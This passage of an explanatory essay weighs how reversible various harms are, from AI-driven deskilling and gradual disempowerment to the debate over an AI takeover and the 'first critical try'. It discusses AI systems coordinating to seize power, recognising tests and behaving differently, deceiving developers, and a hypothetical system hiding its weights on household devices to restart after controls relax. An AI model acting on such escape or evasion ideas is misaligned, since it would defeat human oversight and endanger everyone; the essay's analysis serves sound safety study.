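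That test also used only the first equation, with the level of delegation as an external input. At any fixed level of delegation, the first equation has a single stable level of skill, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for two stable states. The trap exists only if people are free to delegate more as their skill declines. A hospital would remove the trap by fixing the share of scans its doctors read unaided.

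In the model, the loss of skill is nearly permanent largely because learning is assumed to require existing skill. Park and colleagues state that if people have lost all their skill and the AI disappears (D = 0), regaining half of full skill would take about 2,000 steps with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Solving their equation gives 92 steps. The larger figure does not account for faster learning as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 steps, which is correct for people who start with a skill of 0.01.

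Forgetting takes about as long. If β is also 0.05, people who delegate everything fall from full skill to 1% in 92 steps. These numbers therefore don't support Park and colleagues' warning that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

Teaching shortens the recovery further. When Park and colleagues raised ε to 0.25, the recovery time fell from 77.8 steps to 28. A high ε suits an individual with a good teacher, while a low one suits a profession that has closed its training programmes and has no teachers left. The model also treats a lapsed expert like a beginner, although psychologists have known since Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

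If the AI stays available, the equations make complete dependence stable at every level of K, even zero, where unskilled people keep delegating to a useless AI because everyone else does. Making the AI worse would never bring the skill back, just as no cut in phosphorus clears the most polluted kind of lake. In reality, though, an employer would switch off a useless tool.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states. Nobody has tested the predicted failure to recover. They cite the Turkish trial as preliminary support, claiming that pupils with the tutor version recovered and the others had persistent deficits. But the pupils took the exam minutes after practice, so the results cannot show recovery or a persistent deficit.

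### An experiment on relearning

A direct test would measure how fast people relearn. In Park and colleagues' model, someone left with 5% of full skill and no AI improves less than a quarter as fast as someone with 50%. If people close a fixed share of their remaining gap to full skill each week, the less skilled person improves almost twice as fast as the other.

Researchers could randomly assign trainees to delegate none, half or nearly all of their work to AI for a year, using recorded colonoscopies so that no patient is at risk. They would then remove the AI, give everyone the same practice, and test them every month until their scores levelled off. The group that never used AI would show how much people improve with time alone, which the Norwegian trial could not isolate.

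To test for two stable states, researchers would also have to let people choose how much to delegate while raising the AI's quality in stages and then lowering it again. If people delegated more on the way down than at the same quality on the way up, there would be a hysteresis loop. Holding the quality constant afterwards would show whether the loop was only a delay.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. Any lasting loss of skill would carry over from one period into the next, so the periods without AI would need to be long enough to show whether the loss fades.

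### From lost skills to lost influence

People can also lose influence over their institutions while keeping their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people leverage even when their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. As AI does more of the work, institutions can manage with fewer people and have less reason to serve them.

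Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another. A government that depended on income tax might come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, and so listen to them more than to voters. The companies could then obtain rules that favour further automation. People could also lose influence over culture if AI systems produce most of what they read and watch, including arguments about whether these losses are a problem. In the worst case, people can no longer change course and may not be able to secure what they need to live.

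*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

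Each step on such a path could be reversible even though the whole path is not. If ten hospitals each hand the reading of a certain scan to AI and stop training doctors to do it, the first to change its mind can hire doctors from the others. Once the last trained doctors at all ten have retired, a hospital that wants to go back has nobody to hire and nobody who can train new doctors. Each hospital's decision was reversible at the time only because others had not yet made the same one. Species can disappear in the same way, by losing one population at a time.

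*AI as Teammate* (2026) describes the same build-up in a single medical trainee, whose acts of delegation may each be reasonable but together erode the skill. It also calls deskilling the easiest harm of its kind to fix in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced, and the most visible, because previously good scores fall. But the decline is visible only if someone tests people without the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's scores with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

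### Could people reverse it?

Institutions have noticed such losses before and acted. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended since 2013 that airline pilots do more manual flying. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. The fact that skills can be retaught weakens Park and colleagues' claim that such losses are nearly permanent. The Navy could revive the subject easily because books and experienced navigators still existed. Unwritten knowledge is more vulnerable. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, include the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the harms they expect from AI's spread.

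These examples are weaker evidence about political influence. A navy can order its officers to take a navigation course, but citizens who have lost their leverage can't regain it by studying. On the other hand, losing a skill needn't mean losing control. Ministers who can't fly a plane still regulate airlines, because they rely on inspectors, courts and accident investigators. The studies of doctors and students therefore only indirectly support the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons.

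Critics reply that the incentives to keep control won't disappear. Company owners lose money when nobody can check their AI's work, politicians want to keep their power, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition can override all of these incentives. A company that keeps its people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fear its rivals, so each gives up more control than it would if the others held back. Reversing the process would then depend on people agreeing on limits while governments still need their work, taxes and cooperation.

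## AI takeover and the first critical try

A slow loss of influence would give people time to agree on limits, but a sudden takeover by an AI system might not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such a takeover would kill everyone, so developers must prevent it on the first try. He made this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) and returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task.

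### The argument step by step

Both essays concern alignment, the work of giving an AI system goals that are compatible with people's survival. The argument has five steps:

1. Someone will build an AI system that could disempower humanity if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will try and succeed, and nobody will get another attempt.
3. People can survive failed experiments only on systems too weak to do this.
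4. Alignment methods must therefore carry over from weaker systems to dangerous conditions in which nobody has tried them.
5. New methods seldom work the first time in such different conditions, so developers using today's techniques will probably fail.

*AGI Ruin* supports the first step with a point about competition. A careful company could choose to build only weak, safe systems, but Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to build a dangerous system two years after the first one can. For the second step, he argues that more resources would help an AI system with almost any goal, so it could harm people without hating them. For the fourth, he expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems. He reasons that if deliberate deception is a typical problem, about half of the others will appear after it. This estimate assumes ignorance about the order and isn't based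 on measurement.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He writes that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas work. His standard of success is also low, since he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

"First critical try" combines two conditions. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats a try as "first" to the degree that it differs from everything before it, and as "critical" if its failure would already be unacceptable. A flight to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have made the trip safely is critical for the astronauts aboard but hardly a first try.

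A threat of extinction does not always involve a critical try. Another commenter points out that an asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline. If the first mission fails to deflect it and time remains, engineers can learn from the failure and launch a second. Switching on a superintelligence is different because the attempt may destroy the means of correcting a failure and so prevent a second try.

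### Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander is the clearest example of that kind of loss. It reached Mars in July 1976. Its primary mission ended that November, according to NASA, but it was still sending pictures and weather reports six years later. Nobody could visit it to repair it, but engineers could send it new instructions by radio.

Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* why that link had become fragile by 1982. One of the lander's two receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to the main antenna, which a stored program kept pointed at Earth. Communication in both directions depended on that program, which engineers had written to work until 1994.

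The batteries were also wearing out. Three of the four had lost much of their capacity by January 1982. Deep discharges restored some of it, but in one case 80% of the gain was gone within four months. In August experts agreed on a new charging routine, and controllers added it to the instructions they sent the lander. After one of these transmissions, the lander went silent.

According to Yudkowsky, the battery update of 11 November 1982 accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing software. NASA also blames a faulty command from Earth on that date. Yudkowsky writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, but controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. This slip doesn't affect his argument, but the earlier receiver failure matters because the same mistake might have been repairable while the lander had a second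 way to receive commands.

JPL engineers spent four months sending commands to turn on the transmitter, recharge the batteries and point the antenna. JPL's statement *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reports that their one remaining hope was a transmission the lander was programmed to start without a command. They planned to listen for it on 5 May, but never regained contact.

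Grigorev's course platform was almost lost for good too, but Amazon's staff had another way to reach his data, while nobody had another way to reach Viking 1. Yudkowsky concludes that a channel for corrections does not remove the danger of working on something out of reach, because an error can disable the channel itself. The same is true of an AI system that can alter the software its developers would use to correct it. But we can't tell from this example how often such errors happen, and Viking 1 had worked for six years before this one.

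### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe, to illustrate novelty. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. He says the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the chemistry and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not exactly reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

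Yudkowsky's example of ruin, a loss so great that the loser cannot try again, is the Maginot Line. France began building these border forts in 1929 and fell in 1940, after German troops came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had expected. Yudkowsky's essay notes that the French had ignored war games showing the danger there. One commenter, drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux, corrects the usual story by explaining that France built the line to push the main German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle. The line did this, but the army lost the battle.

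Another commenter on the essay points out that Germany also had only one chance, and it won. A single try therefore doesn't make failure likely unless the task is also hard or unfamiliar. France regained its independence in 1944 because allies beyond its borders had kept fighting, whereas a takeover of the whole world would leave nobody outside to help.

### Which AI systems could take over?

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption that AI systems will at some point be able to take over. He ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. After that, people's survival depends on what the systems choose to do.

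Carlsmith begins by arguing that a critical try isn't necessarily alarming. A sip of bottled water is a critical try with respect to poison, but people drink it calmly because poison is so unlikely. Being unable to learn from a fatal mistake is worrying only if the mistake is reasonably likely. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time by practising where the stakes are lower, as with the Moon landing. And even a clumsy developer could be safe if ordinary training happens not to produce AI systems that scheme for power, although going ahead without knowing this would still be frightening.

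He then distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. Copies of a model that work towards the same outcome in the world count as one agent.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people avoid it? | What disaster would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from others | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single agent | That agent tries |
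| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others | All the agents in the group try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Separate bids for power within a short period would disempower nearly everyone | Harder still, because preventing coordination isn't enough | The agents all seek power within that period |
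| Long-term correlation | Separate bids over a long period would do the same | Easier than with a short period, because people have time to correct each bid | The agents all seek power at some point in the longer period |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has a unilateral advantage. Power, including power from AI, would have to stay widely distributed, and defences would have to keep improving. This would be hard if one system started far ahead or could rapidly copy and improve itself.

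Preventing a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage. Suppose agent A is so capable that people need agents B, C and D to restrain it. If all four cooperate, they may be able to take over. People could reduce this danger by relying more on their own work, on AI that doesn't act as an agent, and on technology they can verify. They could also try to stop the agents from coordinating, but Carlsmith expects that to be hard with superintelligent agents in settings people don't understand. If development continues unabated, he thinks some group of agents will probably gain this kind of advantage.

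People could also lose control to agents that never cooperate with each other. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them a reason to seek power at once, and one agent's attempt might prompt others. Whether people keep control then depends on how quickly they recover from each attempt. If two attempts come a few days apart, people may still be dealing with the first when the second begins, but a gap of six months might be enough for them to regain full control.

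In Carlsmith's analysis, there need not be one identifiable moment that decides everything. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and each new system may have a better chance than the last. People could also lose control without any AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as in gradual disempowerment.

### Learning enough beforehand

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that there will be a critical try and that AI systems might abruptly and permanently disempower humanity. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims.

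Christiano expects people to learn a lot. Developers train AI continuously as its abilities grow, so their methods don't have to keep working across one enormous leap. Before a system can do something decisive, other systems will have done slightly less impressive things. Researchers can study deception in advance, and AI may speed up alignment research before becoming catastrophically dangerous. Christiano worries more about how institutions will behave. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience may not force them to solve it until it is too late.

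Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, added that AI systems might attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct it. He restated his position in a 2026 comment on *Irretrievability*, writing that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can change this probability substantially. The preparation he describes includes research on those systems, stronger defences in the wider world, and research by the AI systems themselves.

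Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, considers two readings of "one try" and objects to both. The first is that everyone will die if the first general AI system is misaligned. Barnett replies that early general systems are too weak to disempower humanity, so developers will have aligned many of them before any becomes strong enough. He suggests that "last try" would describe the decisive attempt better. The second reading is that people cannot reverse the decision to deploy AI widely. Barnett accepts that this may be true, but says it is also true of electricity, the internet and most other technology.

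Yudkowsky's definition avoids Barnett's first objection because it refers to the first system at a dangerous level of capability. Calling that system the last try would change only the name. Barnett's more substantial point is that earlier attempts will provide evidence about how hard alignment is, a view close to that of Christiano and Marks.

Yudkowsky answers that a project can fail irretrievably even if many of its parts can fail and be fixed. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but it usually can't start again once the money has run out. France could lose many skirmishes and keep fighting, but it could not lose the war and then rebuild the Maginot Line. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole project can recover from failure because its parts can.

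He also rejects as a caricature the idea that people should learn nothing from weaker AI. Humanity learned from earlier space probes, he writes, but "had not learned enough" to get Mars Observer to Mars. A commenter defending him compares the dispute to an argument about rent. One person asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay it, and the other replies that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

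This defence clears up a misunderstanding, but it does not show that people will learn too little. Marks and another commenter on the essay both describe the remaining disagreement as a quantitative one about how useful work on weaker systems will be. Analogies with probes and forts cannot determine how useful that work will be.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect AI to be a harder case than a probe. Lending someone ten dollars reveals little about whether they would steal a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Kokotajlo similarly argues that a rocket behaves the same way whether or not engineers are testing it, but a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave differently.

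Gradual progress helps only if the early steps make the later ones safer. One commenter imagines physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then one with two-tenths, doesn't protect them unless they learn something about the large explosion from the small ones. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if successive AI systems are similar in the ways that matter for alignment.

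Another comment on *Irretrievability* calls "one-shot" a counterproductive dichotomy, because every problem is new to some degree and the phrase makes people think they must defend experiments in general. The commenter would rather argue about whether aligning a superintelligence is at least as hard as sending a probe to Mars, and how bad failure would be.

### More than one critical try

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI systems may help to build the next. In his comment on the essay, he estimates that a single try would have about a two-in-three chance of success if novelty and ordinary over-optimism were the only problems. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed 44% of the time. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of AI and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies proceed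 with their current plans. He admits that he has no good quantitative method for these estimates.

The outcome of a long series depends on how quickly the risk falls. In the table below, the first try has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and the tries are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Risk at successive tries | Chance of surviving 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 80% | 11% | Almost 0 |
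| 20% divided by the number of the try (20%, 10%, 6.7%...) | 80% | 54% | 34% |
| Halves each time (20%, 10%, 5%...) | 80% | 65% | 65% |

In the middle row, each try is safer than the one before, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero if the tries never end. Long-term survival therefore depends on people learning quickly enough or no longer taking such risks. Marks expects only a finite number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or with AI systems that can manage the problem from then on. The assumption that the tries are independent may also be wrong. If the main danger is one flaw that all the systems share, surviving the first few tries is encouraging evidence about the rest.

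Developers may be able to make some tries less critical. Kokotajlo suggests realistic tests, which would make a later try less novel, and layers of monitoring, which would make a failure less likely to be final. One commenter places much hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because it might reveal a problem while people can still stop. Another commenter objects that a company would carry on anyway for fear that competitors would catch up.

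An AI system attempting a takeover might also have only one chance, since people would respond if they caught it. Commenters on *Irretrievability* disagree about how reassuring this is. A system might get several attempts if people failed to notice the early ones, and clumsy failures might convince people that the danger was small.

### Errors that outrun correction

A commenter on the essay proposes replacing the term "one-shot" with ideas from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. In control theory, a situation becomes irrecoverable when errors grow faster than people can correct them. The error on Viking 1 immediately cut off the only channel for correcting it. On Mars Observer, no sensor detected the growing problem, so nobody tried to correct it. France expected a slower German advance and a faster response from its own troops.

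A simple equation, which is not the commenter's, can illustrate this:

dx/dt = gx − c

Suppose an error of size x grows by itself at a rate g per week, and people can correct an amount c each week. The error shrinks if x is below c/g and grows without limit if x is above it. If g is 0.1 and c is 5, the threshold is 50, so people can repair an error of 40. If the error also damages the means of correction and cuts c to 3, the threshold drops to 30, and the same error grows without limit.

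Faster growth is dangerous both because an error reaches a given threshold sooner and because the threshold itself falls. With g at 0.1, an unnoticed error of 10 takes about 16 weeks to reach the threshold of 50. Doubling g lowers the threshold to 25 and leaves less than five weeks to notice the problem and respond.

This approach replaces an argument about what counts as a try with quantities that people might estimate, such as how fast harm spreads and how soon anyone notices. It is less suited to an AI system that resists correction, because such a system would try to reduce c. The commenter acknowledges that a problem with a strategic opponent goes beyond classical control theory.

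### What evidence can test

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The three questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. All three are at least partly empirical.

The third step of Yudkowsky's argument is almost true by definition, because a test isn't safe if its failure could kill everyone. But whether a system is "too weak" to take over depends on the rest of the world as well as on the system. With better defences, people could safely test systems that would be dangerous today, so keeping power distributed, as Carlsmith recommends, would also allow more informative experiments.

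Whether an AI system could take over depends on more than its intelligence. Kraus points out that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, closer monitoring and opposition from other AI systems could all make a takeover harder. He also criticises the book for describing a takeover in a world that barely reacts to AI. In its story, there is no meaningful AI regulation, and a team that does no real safety testing builds a system able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

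In reality, by 2026 developers were testing models for dangerous behaviour and the EU had an AI law. This supports Kraus's criticism that the story neglects how the rest of the world would change, though it doesn't show that the tests or the law are adequate.

The database deletions are small-scale evidence about whether people could recover. The agents that removed Grigorev's and Crane's backups apparently did so by mistake, so an AI system can damage the means of correction without planning to. Both owners recovered with outside help, but nobody has shown that such help would still be available after a much larger failure.

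Most of the dispute is about how well alignment methods carry over to new conditions. Dubiński and colleagues' study of conditional misalignment is a small test of this. As Yudkowsky would expect, their repair of GPT-4o did not fully carry over to prompts outside the standard tests. The study also fits Christiano's expectations, because the researchers found the problem while it was harmless and published it for others to use.

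That experiment cannot measure the step from a safe system to one that could take over. Kraus doubts that there will be a clean break between the two, and thinks that without one, improving safety from one generation to the next could remain useful. But even if ability rises gradually, a system could still cross a threshold where a takeover attempt that would have failed before would succeed.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* asks whether safety researchers at the leading companies think they learn a great deal from one model to the next. The researchers could answer by publicly predicting, before training each new model, which alignment methods will still work on it, and then reporting how many did. A long run of correct predictions would strengthen Christiano's case, and frequent surprises would strengthen Yudkowsky's, even though the record would include only models that people had survived.

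## How the cases compare, and which question serves better

The table below lists the answers to the five questions about reversibility for each of the eight cases. Plain text is what somebody measured or reported, and italics mark conjecture.

| Case | Mends once the cause stops? | How far must people push the cause back? | Recovery time | Cost | Do the means of correction survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
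| Lake Veluwe | No | To about half the phosphorus level at which the stoneworts vanished | 17 years | Phosphorus cuts, winter flushing and six years of removing bream | Yes |
| Peter Lake, 2015 bloom | Yes | Stopping the fertiliser was enough | Weeks | Constant monitoring | Yes |
| Northern cod | Not for the first three years | Almost no fishing; *a smaller cut might have worked* | 34 years to "healthy" status | Tens of thousands of jobs | Yes, including some of the fish |
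| Deleted databases | No | Does not apply | Hours to days; some data never | From very little to a lost day of business | Usually, because someone else held a copy |
| Retrained models | No | Fewer than 150 good examples after 6,000 bad ones | 35 training steps for most of the effect | Little computing, but traces can remain | Yes, *unless every saved copy has the fault* |
| GPT-4o and open weights | The flattery did; *harm to some users may not have* | Back to the previous version | About a day if hosted; never if published | Protests and disrupted work | Yes if hosted; no if published |
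| Lost human skills | *Probably, with practice* | *Some work without AI, perhaps permanently* | *Unknown* | *Teaching and practice* | *Yes, while teachers remain* |
| AI takeover | *No* | *No level is low enough* | *Never* | *Possibly everyone's life* | *No* |

There is less evidence for the entries towards the bottom of the table, where the stakes are highest. Researchers watched Peter Lake closely, but nobody has seen an AI takeover, so every entry in the last row either is a guess or follows from how people define the event.

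### What the recoveries had in common

Each recovery started from something that had survived the damage. Northern cod regrew from a remnant that included the fish in Smith Sound, Grigorev's course platform was restored from a snapshot he couldn't see, and OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o. The size of the loss mattered less. The cod stock recovered after falling to under 1% of its 1962 weight, but the bucardo had no living member left to breed from.

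Whether a failure could be reversed also depended on the remedy, just as some lakes need flushing as well as a cut in phosphorus to recover. Calling a failure irreversible means little without saying which remedies are available.

The passage of time affected the chances of reversal differently across the cases, so anyone who proposes to wait for a recovery needs to know which situation they are in. The cod benefited from time because their food supply improved. For the deleted databases, time only gave people a chance to find a copy, and such a loss can become permanent once a backup expires. GPT-4o became harder to withdraw as users built their routines around it, and lost skills would become harder to recover as the last good teachers retired.

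### Where the comparison with ecosystems fails

Ecologists can often compare many lakes. Davidson and colleagues had 902, and the Peter Lake team had a similar lake next door. With only one collapse of northern cod to study, scientists still can't say for certain why recovery took so long. A worldwide AI catastrophe would also be a single case with nothing to compare it with, and possibly nobody would be left to study it.

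A lake doesn't resist repair, as an AI system might. Bream stir up the mud whether or not anyone is trying to clear the water. Gruetzemacher bases a plan for responding to loss of control on this difference. If AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, disconnecting them stops the problem. Circuit breakers can do this automatically, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge.

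A system that deliberately undermines human control would adapt to each countermeasure. People would have to contain it by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on, and then make sure no working copy survived. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical examples, the system hides its weights across household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when restrictions are relaxed. Lakes also relapse, for example when managers remove fish without reducing nutrients, but the timing is not strategic.

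People can also copy software exactly, but not an ecosystem. That makes a saved model easy to restore and a published one almost impossible to withdraw.

The folded curve has little support outside ecology, since nobody has shown two stable states in retrained models or in human skill. The ecological cases are more useful for the questions they raise about recovery than for the curve.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

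Suppose a government can log an old redwood forest now or wait ten years. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed choices of this kind, as Henry did in the same year. To use invented numbers, logging now is worth 60. The standing forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth nothing or 100, perhaps because a rare species lives there. Keeping it for good is therefore worth 50 on average, so a simple comparison favours logging.

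That comparison leaves out the chance to learn. If the government waits, it can survey the forest first. Half the time it will find that the forest is worth 100 and keep it. The other half it will log the forest after all, for 55, because the delay costs 5. On average, waiting is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55 = 77.5

which is 17.5 more than logging now. If the government waited but learned nothing, its best choice would be to log later for 55. The information is therefore worth 77.5 − 55 = 22.5. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that it measures only what learning adds if one waits. A positive value doesn't by itself justify waiting, because waiting has costs too. Here the delay costs 5, which leaves the advantage of 17.5.

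Now suppose people could restore the forest if it turned out to be valuable. The table shows how the decision changes with the cost of restoring it.

| Cost of restoring the forest | Value of logging now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration impossible | 60 | 77.5 | Wait |
| 80 | 70 | 77.5 | Wait |
| 65 | 77.5 | 77.5 | No difference |
| 40 | 90 | 77.5 | Log now |

Logging now would be a mistake if the damage cost 80 to repair, but the right choice if it cost 40. The damage is reversible in both cases, so knowing only that it is reversible isn't enough to decide whether to log now.

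The result also depends on how much people can expect to learn. If the survey has a chance q of giving an answer, waiting is worth 55 + 22.5q, so logging now is better when q is below about 22%. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about something similar. The government can survey the forest without cutting it down, but researchers learn much of what they know about AI by building it. If they can learn a lot about stronger systems from weaker ones, developing AI slowly provides information for later decisions. If they can learn little, going slowly helps only if people use the time for something else, such as theory or better defences.

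Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions can't be recovered, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power may create other lasting risks. Similarly, if delaying an AI system also delays a cure, people die in the meantime whom the cure could have saved.

Flexibility is not always desirable. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would make a bad decision when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of such arrangements "precommitment value". An automatic circuit breaker for AI systems would have this value, because a company in the middle of a crisis might otherwise decide to keep the system running.

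### Two meanings of irreversible harm

In the literal sense, every loss is irreversible because nobody can go back in time. Crane recovered his data, for example, but he could not recover the Saturday he lost. Sunstein therefore identifies two narrower meanings. The first comes from economics and concerns options, as in the forest example. If a decision would be hard to undo and people expect to learn more, they should be willing to pay something to keep the choice open.

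The second meaning comes from environmental ethics. When people say that the loss of a species is irreversible, they often mean that nothing, including money, can replace the species. This doesn't make it infinitely valuable, since people still decide how much to spend on saving it. Sunstein thinks the first meaning suits climate change best and the second suits extinction.

The AI cases divide in a similar way. A restored database is as good as the original, so its loss matters only in the first sense. A death is also irreversible in the second sense. The GPT-4o case is disputed, because OpenAI offered newer models as substitutes while many protesters insisted that nothing was equivalent. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also allows for losses where people can do something to repair the loss, but not enough, and where outsiders may never know whether it was enough.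 Compensation for a bereaved family is an example.

Grading failures by the cost of recovery works well when what was lost can be rebuilt. For example, an engineer can estimate the cost of rebuilding a database. The method works badly when a person dies, because recovery is impossible and there is no cost to estimate.

Permanence alone is not a reason for much caution. Sunstein's example is the removal of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent. The LLaMA leak was permanent too, but the harm from those early models was limited. A scale that measured only recovery time would rank both above the closure of the cod fishery.

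### A century or for ever

How much worse is a permanent loss than a very long one? Suppose that a failure costs 1 unit a year until people recover from it. Economists usually discount later losses, counting each one for less the further away it is. At a rate of 3%, a loss that lasts n years adds up to

(1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) / 0.03

The table gives the totals for several discount rates.

| Discount rate | Loss lasts 10 years | Loss lasts 100 years | Loss is permanent |
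|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.5 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 63.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 95.1 | 1,000 |
| None, counting a million years | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At a 3% discount rate, a loss that lasts a century is 95% as bad as one that never ends. Even a 32-year loss, the length of the cod fishery's closure, is 61% as bad. At that rate, someone has little reason to care whether a lake takes a thousand years to clear or never does. Without discounting, the permanent loss is ten thousand times as bad as the century-long one.

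The choice of discount rate is partly ethical. Sunstein quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought it makes no sense for people today to pay for the problems of future generations, who will probably be richer. This is a better reason to discount money than lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs, which rules out discounting lives merely because they are in the future.

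The philosophical literature on existential risk starts from this difference between long and permanent losses. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) distinguishes endurable disasters, from which people can recover, from terminal ones. A brutal ten-year worldwide dictatorship would be endurable in this sense because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss as being locked into a bad set of futures. He includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia.

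Bostrom's later paper uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might continue for a billion years. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

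These totals assume that humanity will survive for an extremely long time if it avoids the catastrophe. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, its expected future would be about a thousand years, and a permanent loss would come to about 1,000 units instead of a million. Permanent loss would still be the worst outcome in the table, but by a far smaller margin. Bostrom's figure holds only if the total risk falls to a very low level and stays there.

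### Reasons to ask how hard recovery would be

A question about recovery covers slow failures, which involve no decisive attempt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

p × (1 − Q) + s

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, Q is the probability of avoiding permanent loss if one happens, and s is the probability of permanent loss without one. Gradual disempowerment and the similar scenario that Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture" both count towards s. People who look only for a dangerous launch or a takeover attempt could reduce p to zero without changing s.

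Dangers can also accumulate across many ordinary actions. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, consider AI agents that each take a small risk of causing an irreversible loss. If the risk is one in 100,000 per action and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1% after a thousand actions and 63% after a hundred thousand, though none of those actions would look like a critical try. Shu and Wei define irreversible decisions by their high expected cost of reversal, and propose that AI systems should never have the authority to make them. Someone still has to decide what cost is too high, but the rule doesn't require proof that a system will always behave well.

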